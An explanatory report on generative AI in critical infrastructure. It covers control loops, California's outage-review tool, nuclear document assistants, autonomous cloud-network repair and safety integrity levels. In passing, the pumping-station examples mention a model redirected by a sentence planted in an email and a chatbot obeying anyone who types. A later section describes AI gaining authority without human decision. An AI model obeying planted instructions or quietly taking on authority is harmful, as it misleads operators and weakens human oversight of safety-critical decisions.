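# Generative AI in Critical Automated Systems and the Reliability It Would Need

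## What is a critical automated system, and what would generative AI do in one?

A critical automated system controls a physical process or makes decisions about people, mostly without human involvement, and can cause serious harm when it fails. Power grids, waterworks, railways and chemical plants depend on such systems, as do welfare offices, lenders and emergency departments. Most of these systems run on conventional software, with rules written by engineers and sometimes a statistical forecast. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, operators and vendors have looked for places to add generative models, which are trained to produce text, code, images or actions. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the main kind.

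Here, "AI" can mean very different things, from a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand to a chatbot with access to the circuit breakers.

### Physical processes and decisions about people

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an ordinary office. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, and one reason to automate is that people often cannot keep up that timing.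 One of NIST's examples is a rail control centre whose software monitors sections of track and can stop a train before it enters a flooded section.

Plants often add a safety instrumented system to dangerous processes. This is a second set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to force the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls does not disable it.

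Some critical systems help make decisions about people instead of controlling physical equipment. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples for the EU's AI law, includes a system that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, then makes a recommendation to a case handler. A wrong output here means a lost income, and in a lender or an emergency department it means a refused loan or a patient who waits too long. Such errors can also go unnoticed. An overflowing tank is noticed within minutes, but a wrongly refused claimant looks much like a rightly refused one in the agency's records.

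Lawmakers already treat the two families together. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or priority in emergency care. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The US government's definition of "high-impact AI", which the law firm Wiley quotes in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, likewise covers both access to credit and critical infrastructure.

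The boundary of the category is unclear. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples accompanying the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, counts a system that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but not a platform that only analyses traffic flow. In electricity, it treats anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not if a human operator checks the results. This distinction is harder to apply because a vendor could describe the same product either way. The draft guidelines were open for comment until 23 July 2026.

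### From field devices to the business network

Engineers commonly map an industrial site with the Purdue model, a 1990s scheme whose layers run from the equipment to the company's office network. In December 2025, nine national agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, sorted uses of AI by these layers. The table condenses CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which mixes established uses with potential ones.

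| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models or spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small rugged computers that run control loops, and remote terminal units | Lightweight predictive models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
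| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and SCADA, the software that gathers readings from scattered sites and sends commands back | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, the databases of past measurements | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

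Predictive models, which output a forecast, score or class, are mostly used at levels 0 to 3, while language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the site has exported from its control network.

Part of the reason is technical. NIST notes that some OT needs "reliable, deterministic responses", that many devices have little memory or computing power to spare, and that equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years. A large language model does not fit on such devices, and running one remotely adds delay. By contrast, the work at levels 4 and 5 is mostly with documents.

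*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reviewed government reports and research literature for a workshop at Georgetown University. It traced some uses of AI, such as scanning security logs for anomalies, back to the 1990s, but found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). That finding is two years old, and it was never very strong evidence that there were no such uses, because many of the documents didn't specify which kind of AI they meant.

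### How a language model produces an output

A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs its program in a loop. On each pass, the controller reads its inputs, executes the same instructions ("if the pressure exceeds 8 bar, close the valve") and sets its outputs. The same inputs and stored state give the same result within a known time, and an engineer can point to the line of the program responsible for it.

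A predictive model has no such line, because training sets its numerical weights from past data and nobody writes the rule down. Its output still has a fixed form. For example, a demand forecaster takes in temperature, hour and recent load and returns a number of megawatts. By the next evening, the utility knows the actual demand and can compute the error.

A language model also gets its weights from training, first on very large bodies of text and then on feedback and graded tasks, but its output is open-ended. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

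pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Models that "reason" before answering generate their reasoning the same way.

Suppose the text so far is "The breaker is", and only two continuations matter, "open" with a score of 2 and "closed" with a score of 1. At T = 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, so the same text is completed with "closed" about one time in four. At T = 0.5, the probability of "open" rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. CISA observes that developers usually leave some randomness in on purpose.

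Removing the randomness makes the answer repeatable but not necessarily correct. If the breaker is closed, a model that answers "open" at zero temperature will be wrong on every attempt. The model computes its scores from its weights and the text it is given, so it has no sensor data unless someone includes a reading in that text. Including the reading helps a great deal, but the model still derives its answer through a learned calculation that isn't guaranteed to be correct, and it sometimes produces a fluent falsehood, called a hallucination. This is one reason CISA and its partners concluded that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

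An agent is a generative model connected to tools. The model can write commands as text, for example to query a database, send an email or change a set point. The surrounding software executes each command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model generates a command to open a breaker in the same way as a sentence about opening one, but the command goes to software that executes it.

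### The indirect route

A language model can affect a plant without running in it. An engineer at an office computer asks for control code, or for the threshold at which a protective relay should trip, and loads the answer into a conventional controller. The controller runs it like any other program, many times a second, without the model. In Purdue terms, the model runs at level 4 and its output is used at level 1. CISA expects vendors to sell more devices with built-in AI for "engineering and modifying control", which would shorten the path from the model to the controller.

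This route has an advantage over live control because the code is fixed, so engineers can read, simulate and test it before it controls a pump. NIST also advises operators to leave the key on a PLC in the "Run" position except during programming, so that loading new code requires a deliberate act.

But an error that survives review stays in the code. Suppose the generated code correctly handles full and empty tanks, but not a broken level sensor that reads zero. Whenever a sensor fails that way, at any site using the code, the controller will treat the tank as empty and keep pumping until it overflows. Similarly, if a benefits agency uses a model to turn a statute into eligibility rules and the model gets a rule wrong, even conventional software will apply that error to every claim.

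### Three levels of authority

A model can inform a person (advisory use), act once a person approves (approved action), or act alone (autonomous action). A request to take a power line out of service illustrates how much these uses differ.

Grid companies have to switch lines off to maintain them. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, they usually schedule this months or years ahead, for times when the system is under less stress, and ask permission from a reliability coordinator, which oversees a whole region's grid. California's grid operator, CAISO, fills that role for much of the western United States. Under CAISO's *Outage Coordination Process* (2020), a request includes the start and end times, the equipment involved, the switching boundaries, the work to be done and how long it would take to restore the line. Engineers then study whether the grid would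 perform acceptably with the line out, and whether it still would after another failure. If acceptable performance depends on measures such as limiting the power flow through a corridor, the request needs an operating plan. The coordinator then marks the request as approved, in conflict or denied.

A language model with advisory authority might summarise the request, find similar ones from past years and flag that the operating plan is missing. An engineer would still do the study and set the status. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a roughly similar tool, where operators "retain final decision authority".

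Under approved action, the model would run the study software itself, draft the operating plan and fill in the approval, but nothing would change until an engineer accepted it.

Acting autonomously, the model would set the status to approved. In CAISO's procedure, the outage software then marks the work as in progress at the scheduled start. People could still intervene, because CAISO's *Outage Review and Coordination* (2024) has an operator review the next day's planned outages, and control-room staff can overrule the schedule in real time. With broader authority, the model could also send the switching commands.

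The model might overlook a neighbouring line already due to be out that week. An engineer who runs an independent study will probably find the conflict, since the study has to include other requests that affect the area. An engineer who receives a finished study with no warnings will find the conflict only by redoing part of the work. If no engineer is involved at that stage, the mistake reaches the next-day review or the control room, where the loss of one more line could overload those that remain. The model makes the same error in all three cases, but in advisory use people catch some of its mistakes, so a good record there does not show that the other two uses would be reliable.

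Calling a model "advisory" can also understate its influence. The European Commission's draft examples include a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim for care benefits. The Commission classes this chatbot as high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision, because the chatbot's answers materially influence the outcome. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the claimant's age, is not high-risk as long as the handler reviews what it returns.

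### Reliability and its neighbours

Reliability is how dependably a system does what is required, over a stated time or number of demands and under stated conditions. Even official documents use the word loosely. NIST's guide equates high availability with reliability, and CISA counts availability as part of security, as is customary in computer security.

Availability is the share of time in which a system can be used. A controller that stops working for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time but fails 24 times a day. One that runs for two years and then needs a month of repairs is available only 96% of the time, but is a much better choice for a job that must not stop halfway.

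Capability is what a system can do at its best. Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, and security is protection against people who mean to read, alter or disable the system. A town's pumping station could have any one of the five properties and lack the rest:

- Reliability: a clockwork timer has started the pump at six on every morning it was in service. It can do nothing else, it spends most of the year in the workshop, it will go on filling a full tank, and its cabinet has no lock.
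- Capability: a language model works out a pumping schedule that had defeated the engineers, and on the next attempt produces a useless one. Its remote service often drops out, its commands reach the pumps with no limit check, and a sentence planted in an email can redirect it.
- Availability: a cheap chatbot on the operators' screen responds at every hour of the year. It gets simple questions about valves wrong, suggests dangerous pressures and follows instructions from anyone who can type.
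- Functional safety: a pressure trip stops the pump at the slightest disturbance, so the pipes never burst. The town is often without water, the trip has no other function, and any visitor to the network can set it off.
- Security: a controller sits behind a locked door with no network connection. Its basic program crashes every week and opens the wrong valve on restarting, with no help from an intruder.

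A reliability figure means little without a stated task. The pressure trip, for example, is reliable as a safeguard but useless for supplying water. A remedy for one weakness also may not help with another. SCADA systems usually have many duplicate components so that they can keep running through faults, but NIST warns that this redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

People often confuse a generative model's capability with its reliability. Success on a hard test problem shows that a model can solve such problems. But a grid operator considering the model for outage requests needs to know how often the model fails on the operator's own mix of requests, including unusual ones that come up once in several years.

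## Where is generative AI already used in critical systems, and with how much authority?

Some operators of power grids and nuclear plants use language models in their daily work. In the cases they have described publicly, the model finds documents, checks requests or writes summaries, and a person decides what to do. The main exception is a cloud company's data network, where AI agents diagnose and repair faults on their own.

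### Outage requests in California

CAISO uses Genie, a tool built by its existing software supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), to help review outage requests. CAISO receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing each day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours in total. Khuhro reported these figures in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, after a panel at a 2026 power engineering conference in Montreal. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, so this is the vendor's account, although a CAISO adviser presented the project on the panel.

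Genie consists of several agents with narrow jobs. When Latitude Media covered the pilot in July 2025, one agent read the free-text notes attached to a request, picked out operational keywords using CAISO's own dictionary and flagged discrepancies. Another searched past outages for similar equipment, locations and procedures. A third combined the results into a nightly summary. OATI divided the work this way so that staff could check each agent separately before relying on them together. By the time of the 2026 panel, Genie also had an agent that answers questions about operating procedures and one that monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change.

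Genie answers questions about procedures and past outages using retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches CAISO's records and adds relevant passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. CAISO says this helps mitigate hallucinations, and a reviewer can check the answer against the cited records. But the search can return the wrong passage, or the model can misinterpret the right one.

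The main result is speed. Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. Looking up a procedure or a circuit diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes.

The 40 hours are human review time, while the eight minutes are computer time for a report that people then have to read, so the two can't be compared as before and after. A fair comparison would need the analyst hours that remain. In July 2025 CAISO was still working out how long a review took without Genie, and Khuhro gives no later figure for the hours saved. Spread over 700 new requests, 40 hours is about three and a half minutes each, so reviewers never had much time to redo an analysis from scratch.

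Khuhro also gives no error rate. A false alarm from Genie takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a missed problem could do far more harm. Suppose 20 of the 500 requests contain a serious mistake and Genie misses one in ten of those. Two faulty requests would reach the reviewers unflagged every night, and catching them would depend on how carefully people read unflagged requests. When an audience member at the panel asked how to test for missed events, the panellists recommended comparing the AI's output with classical methods, validating each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defence. The write-up includes no results from such a test.

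Genie's role is advisory. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro calls some agents "autonomous" because an event or the coordinating software can start them without a request from a person. These agents analyze, monitor and advise, and Khuhro doesn't mention them approving requests or switching equipment.

CAISO describes Genie more cautiously than OATI does, as a prototype subject to testing, review and executive approval, with benefits that depend on meeting performance targets. At the end of 2025, CAISO's chief executive still called it a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025). The evidence that Genie has since gone into production is OATI's write-up of the panel.

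That write-up presents three efforts as deployments, but only CAISO's is clearly running in a control room. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described an architecture in which agents would query grid data and call conventional power-flow software. EPRI presented a vision of a future control room and a joint project in which utilities and vendors choose and demonstrate uses for AI.

### Document assistants in nuclear plants

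The best-known nuclear case is at Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), uses a search tool called Neutron from the startup Atomic Canyon. The plant has more than 9,000 procedures for operation and maintenance, and its databases hold about two billion pages. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E executive, estimates that staff spend roughly 15,000 hours a year searching them. That is equivalent to about eight full-time employees at a plant with 1,300 workers.

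Much of Neutron searches existing text rather than generating new text. Atomic Canyon trained its core models on the Frontier supercomputer, using about 53 million pages of public records from the US nuclear regulator. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* describes these as sentence embedding models, which turn each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with a worker's question and returns the passages whose lists are most similar. Neutron then uses generative AI to write a short summary of what the search found.

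The summaries and the search fail differently. A bad summary may contain a false statement, but the worker can check it against the document, which the tool does not alter. A bad search leaves a document out. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said the risk was low because workers could "just fall back" to searching the old way. That works when Neutron finds nothing, but less well when it finds nine of ten relevant reports, because the worker has no particular reason to look for the tenth.

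PG&E installed the hardware on site, with no cloud connection. The system first searched public regulatory records, and PG&E later added the plant's own documents. By autumn 2025 all the plant's workers could use it. Zawalick called the system a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker", so it too is advisory. Lauderdale said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". A state-appointed safety committee, which learned of the project from the press, took part in two fact-finding visits and had no safety concerns.

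PG&E's most striking result concerns a problem with a safety valve. In Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026), Zawalick said that a team of 12 would typically have needed about 180 days to gather the documents for such an investigation, and that with Neutron a team of the same size could do it within 40. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes what seems to be the same case and gives 181 days as the length of the whole investigation, not just the search. A plant supervisor called these working days, yet the investigation reportedly took six months, which is 181 calendar days. The 180-day baseline is therefore uncertain, and the 40 days look like an estimate rather than the result of a timed trial. PG&E has probably saved a good deal of searching, but these numbers don't establish how much. They also don't measure how often the search misses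 a relevant document or a summary misstates one.

Other nuclear operators have built similar tools. Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle and Farley plants, has more than 850 active users of Microsoft's Copilot. Employees have made their own Copilot agents, including one that searches records of past equipment problems and one that answers questions about safety procedures. Maintenance planners use the answers when they prepare work packages, the instructions that technicians take to a job. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025), written by a communications manager at the company, reports thousands of documented uses and better efficiency, but gives no measurements of time saved or wrong answers. Southern Nuclear calls these tools agents, but in the uses Burkett describes, they only find and compile information.

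In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies announced the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) says it is available to commercial plants that belong to the industry groups. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA launched with two assistants, one that answers plain-language questions from regulatory and technical documents and one that deals with operating experience. Nuclear Engineering International adds that each answer has citations, which staff can check. NIVA's role is advisory, and its "fleetwide availability" doesn't mean that every plant uses it.

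The next uses would be closer to the equipment. Slides from EPRI (2026) include a third NIVA module for troubleshooting, with "AI-assisted problem diagnosis and resolution". At Diablo Canyon, the director overseeing the project wants to use the search tool to help develop procedures. The model's role would still be advisory, but operators may follow a procedure for years, so an error in it would last much longer than a bad search result.

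### How much of the AI is generative?

Surveys of AI in infrastructure tend to count generative AI together with other kinds. The consultancy ScottMadden has tracked more than 60 AI deployments at more than 10 US nuclear operators, drawing on interviews, vendors' information and a survey of utilities completed in February 2026. Its report *AI in Nuclear Operations* distinguishes generative tools, machine learning for a specific task, and specialised systems that combine AI with physics models or computer vision, but it doesn't give a count for each, so it doesn't show how many of the deployments are generative.

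About 60% of the deployments are in active use with no quantified operating benefit. Engineers and managers say they save time, but few utilities can put a value on it. ScottMadden sells advice on this problem, so its finding calls for some caution, though it fits what PG&E and Southern Nuclear have published.

ScottMadden considers the evidence of lasting value strongest for the specialised systems. Operators have used software to optimise how fuel is arranged in reactor cores across whole fleets and over several operating cycles, and the fuel savings are publicly documented. Claims that "AI" has proved itself in nuclear power may refer to this software, which has little in common with a chatbot that searches manuals.

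The same confusion affects reports about the grid. OATI told GovTech that Genie was, to its knowledge, "the first instance of AI supporting real grid operations". That can only be right if "AI" excludes the predictive models that grid companies already used. Latitude Media noted that most AI tools in the energy sector had focused on forecasting things like load or prices. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes how the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI for some of the work of connecting new power plants. That is evidence that AI helps with grid paperwork and studies, but not that the AI is a language model.

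### The Genesis Mission's grid and reactor projects

The largest set of plans in the United States belongs to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme for using AI in energy, science and national security. The department selected nearly 300 projects in July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). It made another 18 awards in October, bringing the first-year total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

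The DOE's Genesis Mission awards fund research, and only some concern the grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. One award went to Arizona State University to develop a tool for planning how the grid would cope with different scenarios (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). Planners can use such a tool well before any operational decision, so its authority would most likely be advisory. Real-time support is closer to operations, but a grant to develop it is not evidence that a control room uses it.

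Some Genesis work aims at autonomy. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the department that covers both automating reactor control and cutting licensing paperwork at national laboratories. These two uses would need very different evidence, because a person can correct a badly drafted licence application before sending it, whereas a controller's output changes the reactor. Idaho National Laboratory is also working with the chipmaker Nvidia on PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) calls a first-of-its-kind demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. That AI may not be a language model, since a predictive model or an optimiser could also run a control loop.

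Energy Department officials say that AI is already helping to find grid vulnerabilities and to model how critical systems depend on one another, as Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reported in November. Finding a vulnerability is advisory work, because someone else has to decide whether and how to fix it.

### Autonomous repair in a cloud network

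The clearest case of autonomous action is in a cloud provider's network, whose routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls connect its data centres and serve millions of customers. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes the system without naming the provider, though Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking division. Telephone carriers run much of the same kind of equipment.

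Suppose a router starts dropping traffic. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system is allowed to handle that category. A planning agent works out the likely cause and chooses a remedy from a library of playbooks, which encode how engineers fixed similar faults. An execution agent saves the router's current configuration and applies the remedy step by step. A verification agent then checks that the router is healthy, watches for the fault to return, and restores the old configuration if the repair failed.

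The agents have limited permissions. Before each repair, the software estimates which services and customers a failed repair would affect, and whether there is enough spare equipment to manage temporarily without the router. It blocks any action above a set limit and passes the incident to an engineer. Other limits cap how many devices the agents can change at once and how often they can act. Malik writes that the randomness of language models is "fundamentally at odds with the determinism required for safety-critical operations", so the system also runs every generated plan through fixed safety checks.

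Agents earn authority separately for each category of incident, on a scale that maps fairly well onto the three levels of authority:

| Malik's level | Who does what | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0: advisory | The agent suggests an action and a person carries it out | Advisory use |
| 1: supervised | The agent acts after a person approves | Approved action |
| 2: monitored | The agent acts and a person reviews the action afterwards | Autonomous action |
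| 3: autonomous | The agent acts without human involvement in approved categories | Autonomous action |
| 4: self-improving | The agent can also refine its own procedures | Autonomous action, with some control over the rules |

At the "monitored" level, the agent changes the network without prior approval, and a person reviews the action afterward. To move up a level, agents must meet thresholds over a minimum period on several measures, including how often they succeed, how often the system has to undo a repair and how often people overrule them. If failures in a category exceed a limit, the system automatically demotes the agents for that category.

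Malik reports that after several months, the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help. Repair times fell from hours to minutes. The agents acted unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases, none of which had an effect that customers could see. Malik also reports no critical incidents.

These results are better than any the advisory projects have published, and they cover at least one kind of error, but they still leave large gaps. The 90% applies to familiar faults, while engineers handle new and unusual ones. If familiar faults made up half of all incidents, the agents would be resolving about 45% of the total.

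The reported 5% counts only unnecessary actions, although Malik's criteria for promoting an agent define the false positive rate as including actions that were "unnecessary or incorrect". If an agent correctly noticed a fault but applied the wrong remedy, the 5% would not include that error.

Malik doesn't say how many incidents or repairs there were, and a record of no critical incidents means much less after 200 repairs than after 200,000. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the figures. The paper is good evidence that a large operator lets agents repair its network, but weaker evidence of how reliably they do it.

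### Why the data network went first

Several features of network repair make autonomy easier. The system can restore the old configuration from a file within minutes, and spare routes can carry the traffic in the meantime. Familiar faults recur often enough for engineers to build a record for each type of fault, and a health check soon shows whether the repair worked.

Few of these features carry over to the other cases. An operator can close a breaker again, but that won't undo a blackout if other lines have already overloaded. If a nuclear engineer relies on an incomplete set of valve records, no equivalent of a router's health check will reveal the gap that afternoon. Mistakes in hospitals and benefits offices can be even harder to put right, since a patient may not recover from a wrong dose and a wrongly refused claimant may never appeal. So Malik's results are a poor guide to what would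 happen if those organisations gave agents the same freedom.

CAISO's outage requests are a more plausible candidate than most for giving generative AI more authority. Hundreds arrive every day, many are presumably routine, and engineers already review them. Before letting Genie do more, CAISO could compare its findings with the engineers' decisions for months to measure its error rate, which is missing now. The obvious next step would be approved action, but that level has the least evidence. Malik's supervised level is the only example among these deployments, and Malik reports no separate results for it.

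AI can also gain authority without anyone deciding to grant it. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society told The Markup that she doubted the use of generative AI at Diablo Canyon would stop at one kind of task. Authority can also grow within an existing task. US nuclear workers file a condition report when they notice a problem, and a committee screens the reports for importance. Machine learning can now do a first screening, and ScottMadden suggests that plants ask whether every report still needs to reach the committee. If some reports skip the committee, the model makes the final decision on them, even though it controls no equipment and its official role is to help the committee. The same would happen at CAISO if busy reviewers stopped reading the requests that Genie had not flagged.

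## How reliable does a critical system have to be?

Engineers set a reliability target for each hazard in a critical system, based on the harm it could do and the other safeguards against it. The same model could therefore be good enough for one job and far too unreliable for another. This method produces a numerical target for physical processes but mostly not for decisions about people, where other safeguards have to replace it.

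### From a hazard to a target

To set a reliability target, an engineer starts with one particular harmful event. An overfilled petrol tank caused the explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. A British report that followed in 2009, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, explains how to set targets for such tanks with a technique called layer of protection analysis.

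The team first judges how bad the event could be. Before Buncefield, engineers would probably have expected a fire and at worst one death on the site. The report tells them to assume an explosion, and to count everyone within 250 metres of the tank as killed unless they are in a building made to withstand it. The team then needs a tolerable frequency for harm that severe. Finally, it lists every fault that could start an overflow, such as a stuck gauge, and adds up how often each would lead to harm:

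frequency of harm = Σ (frequency of the fault × probability that conditions allow harm × probability that every protective layer fails)

Suppose a gauge sticks during filling once in five years. The weather is calm enough for a vapour cloud to form one time in ten, and the operator misses a separate high-level alarm one time in ten. If the cloud always ignites with someone in range, there are 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 fatal explosions a year, or one in 500 years. If the tolerable frequency is one in 100,000 years, an automatic shut-off can fail at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.005 of the time, or once in 200 demands.

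A layer counts in this calculation only if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm that takes its reading from the stuck gauge, for example, is not independent.

The tolerable frequency is a social choice. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable "based on the current values of society" (quoted in Ladkin, 2008, *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*). Ladkin objects that the standard doesn't specify who accepts the risk, or how anyone would find out what those values are.

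Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a more practical scheme, which divides risks into three regions. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular it has since withdrawn, an operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A broadly acceptable risk needs only established good practice. For risks in between, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit. One suggested limit, for risks close to intolerable, was ten times the benefit. An operator who meets the target may therefore still have to add safeguards.

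### The safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band for how much of the protection one safety function must provide. IEC 61508 defines four levels, each with two kinds of failure limit. A function that acts only when something goes wrong, and no more than once a year, has a limit on its probability of failing per demand. The shut-off on the petrol tank is one example, and its limit of 0.005 puts it in SIL 2. A function that acts more often, or that keeps equipment safe continuously, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The first three columns below follow Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), which reproduces the standard's figures. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

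| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

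*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. In low-demand mode, SIL 4 requires only a probability below 10⁻⁴, so the paper's threshold is ten times too strict.

A low failure rate isn't enough to qualify a system for a SIL, because the standard also covers how developers specify, build, test and maintain it. HSE also limits the reliability a plant may claim for equipment and people outside the SIL scheme. For an ordinary control system, the plant may claim no better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is where SIL 1 starts. An operator responding to an alarm is typically assumed to fail one time in ten, or one in a hundred if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

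### Aviation's one in a billion

The strictest well-known target comes from aviation. Under FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on transport aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe failures have looser limits, such as about once in ten million flight hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers.

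The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately because of how British regulators derived it for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Checking this total one hazard at a time was impractical, so the regulators assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

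The FAA stresses that these numbers are not goals for the accident rate. Meeting them is also not enough, because a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. If one wrong output from a language model could bring down an aircraft by itself, the design would break that rule no matter how rarely the model made mistakes.

### From errors per decision to failures per hour

AI developers usually measure errors per question or task, so a model's error rate must be converted before it can be compared with the SIL bands. Suppose a model at a waterworks acts alone and sets the chlorine dose 500 times a day, about once every three minutes. It gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. Most wrong doses are harmless, but one in 1,000 of them makes the water dangerous to drink.

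- 500 decisions a day × 1/1,000 = 0.5 errors a day, or about 180 a year
- 180 errors a year × 1/1,000 = about 0.18 dangerous errors a year
- 0.18 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 0.00002, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, dangerous errors per hour

A model that is right 99.9% of the time would then produce one dangerous dose every five and a half years. SIL 1, the least strict level for continuous operation, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the model's rate is about twice that. To get under the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷, it would have to make fewer than one error in about 208,000 decisions.

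The result depends heavily on the other two inputs. If the model made 50 decisions a day, the same accuracy would give 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour, within the SIL 1 range. If one error in 100 were dangerous, the rate would be ten times higher. The share of errors that are dangerous is the hardest input to estimate, because a waterworks that logged every wrong dose for a year would probably find no dangerous ones.

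An extra protective layer changes how reliable the model has to be. Suppose the waterworks adds a cutoff with its own chlorine sensor, which stops the supply when the reading is too high. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which draws on text from the standards body, gives the hazard rate as the demand rate times the probability that the layer fails on demand. Each dangerous dose is a demand on the cutoff. If the cutoff fails once in 1,000 demands, people receive dangerous water 0.00018 times a year, or once in about 5,500 years.

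The table shows the reverse calculation, which starts from a tolerable rate of one dangerous release in 10,000 years and gives the maximum error rate the model could have.

| Protection besides the model | Chance that it fails when needed | Errors the model may make |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1.8 million decisions |
| Operator with an alarm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 180,000 |
| Automatic cutoff | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
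| Both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 180 |

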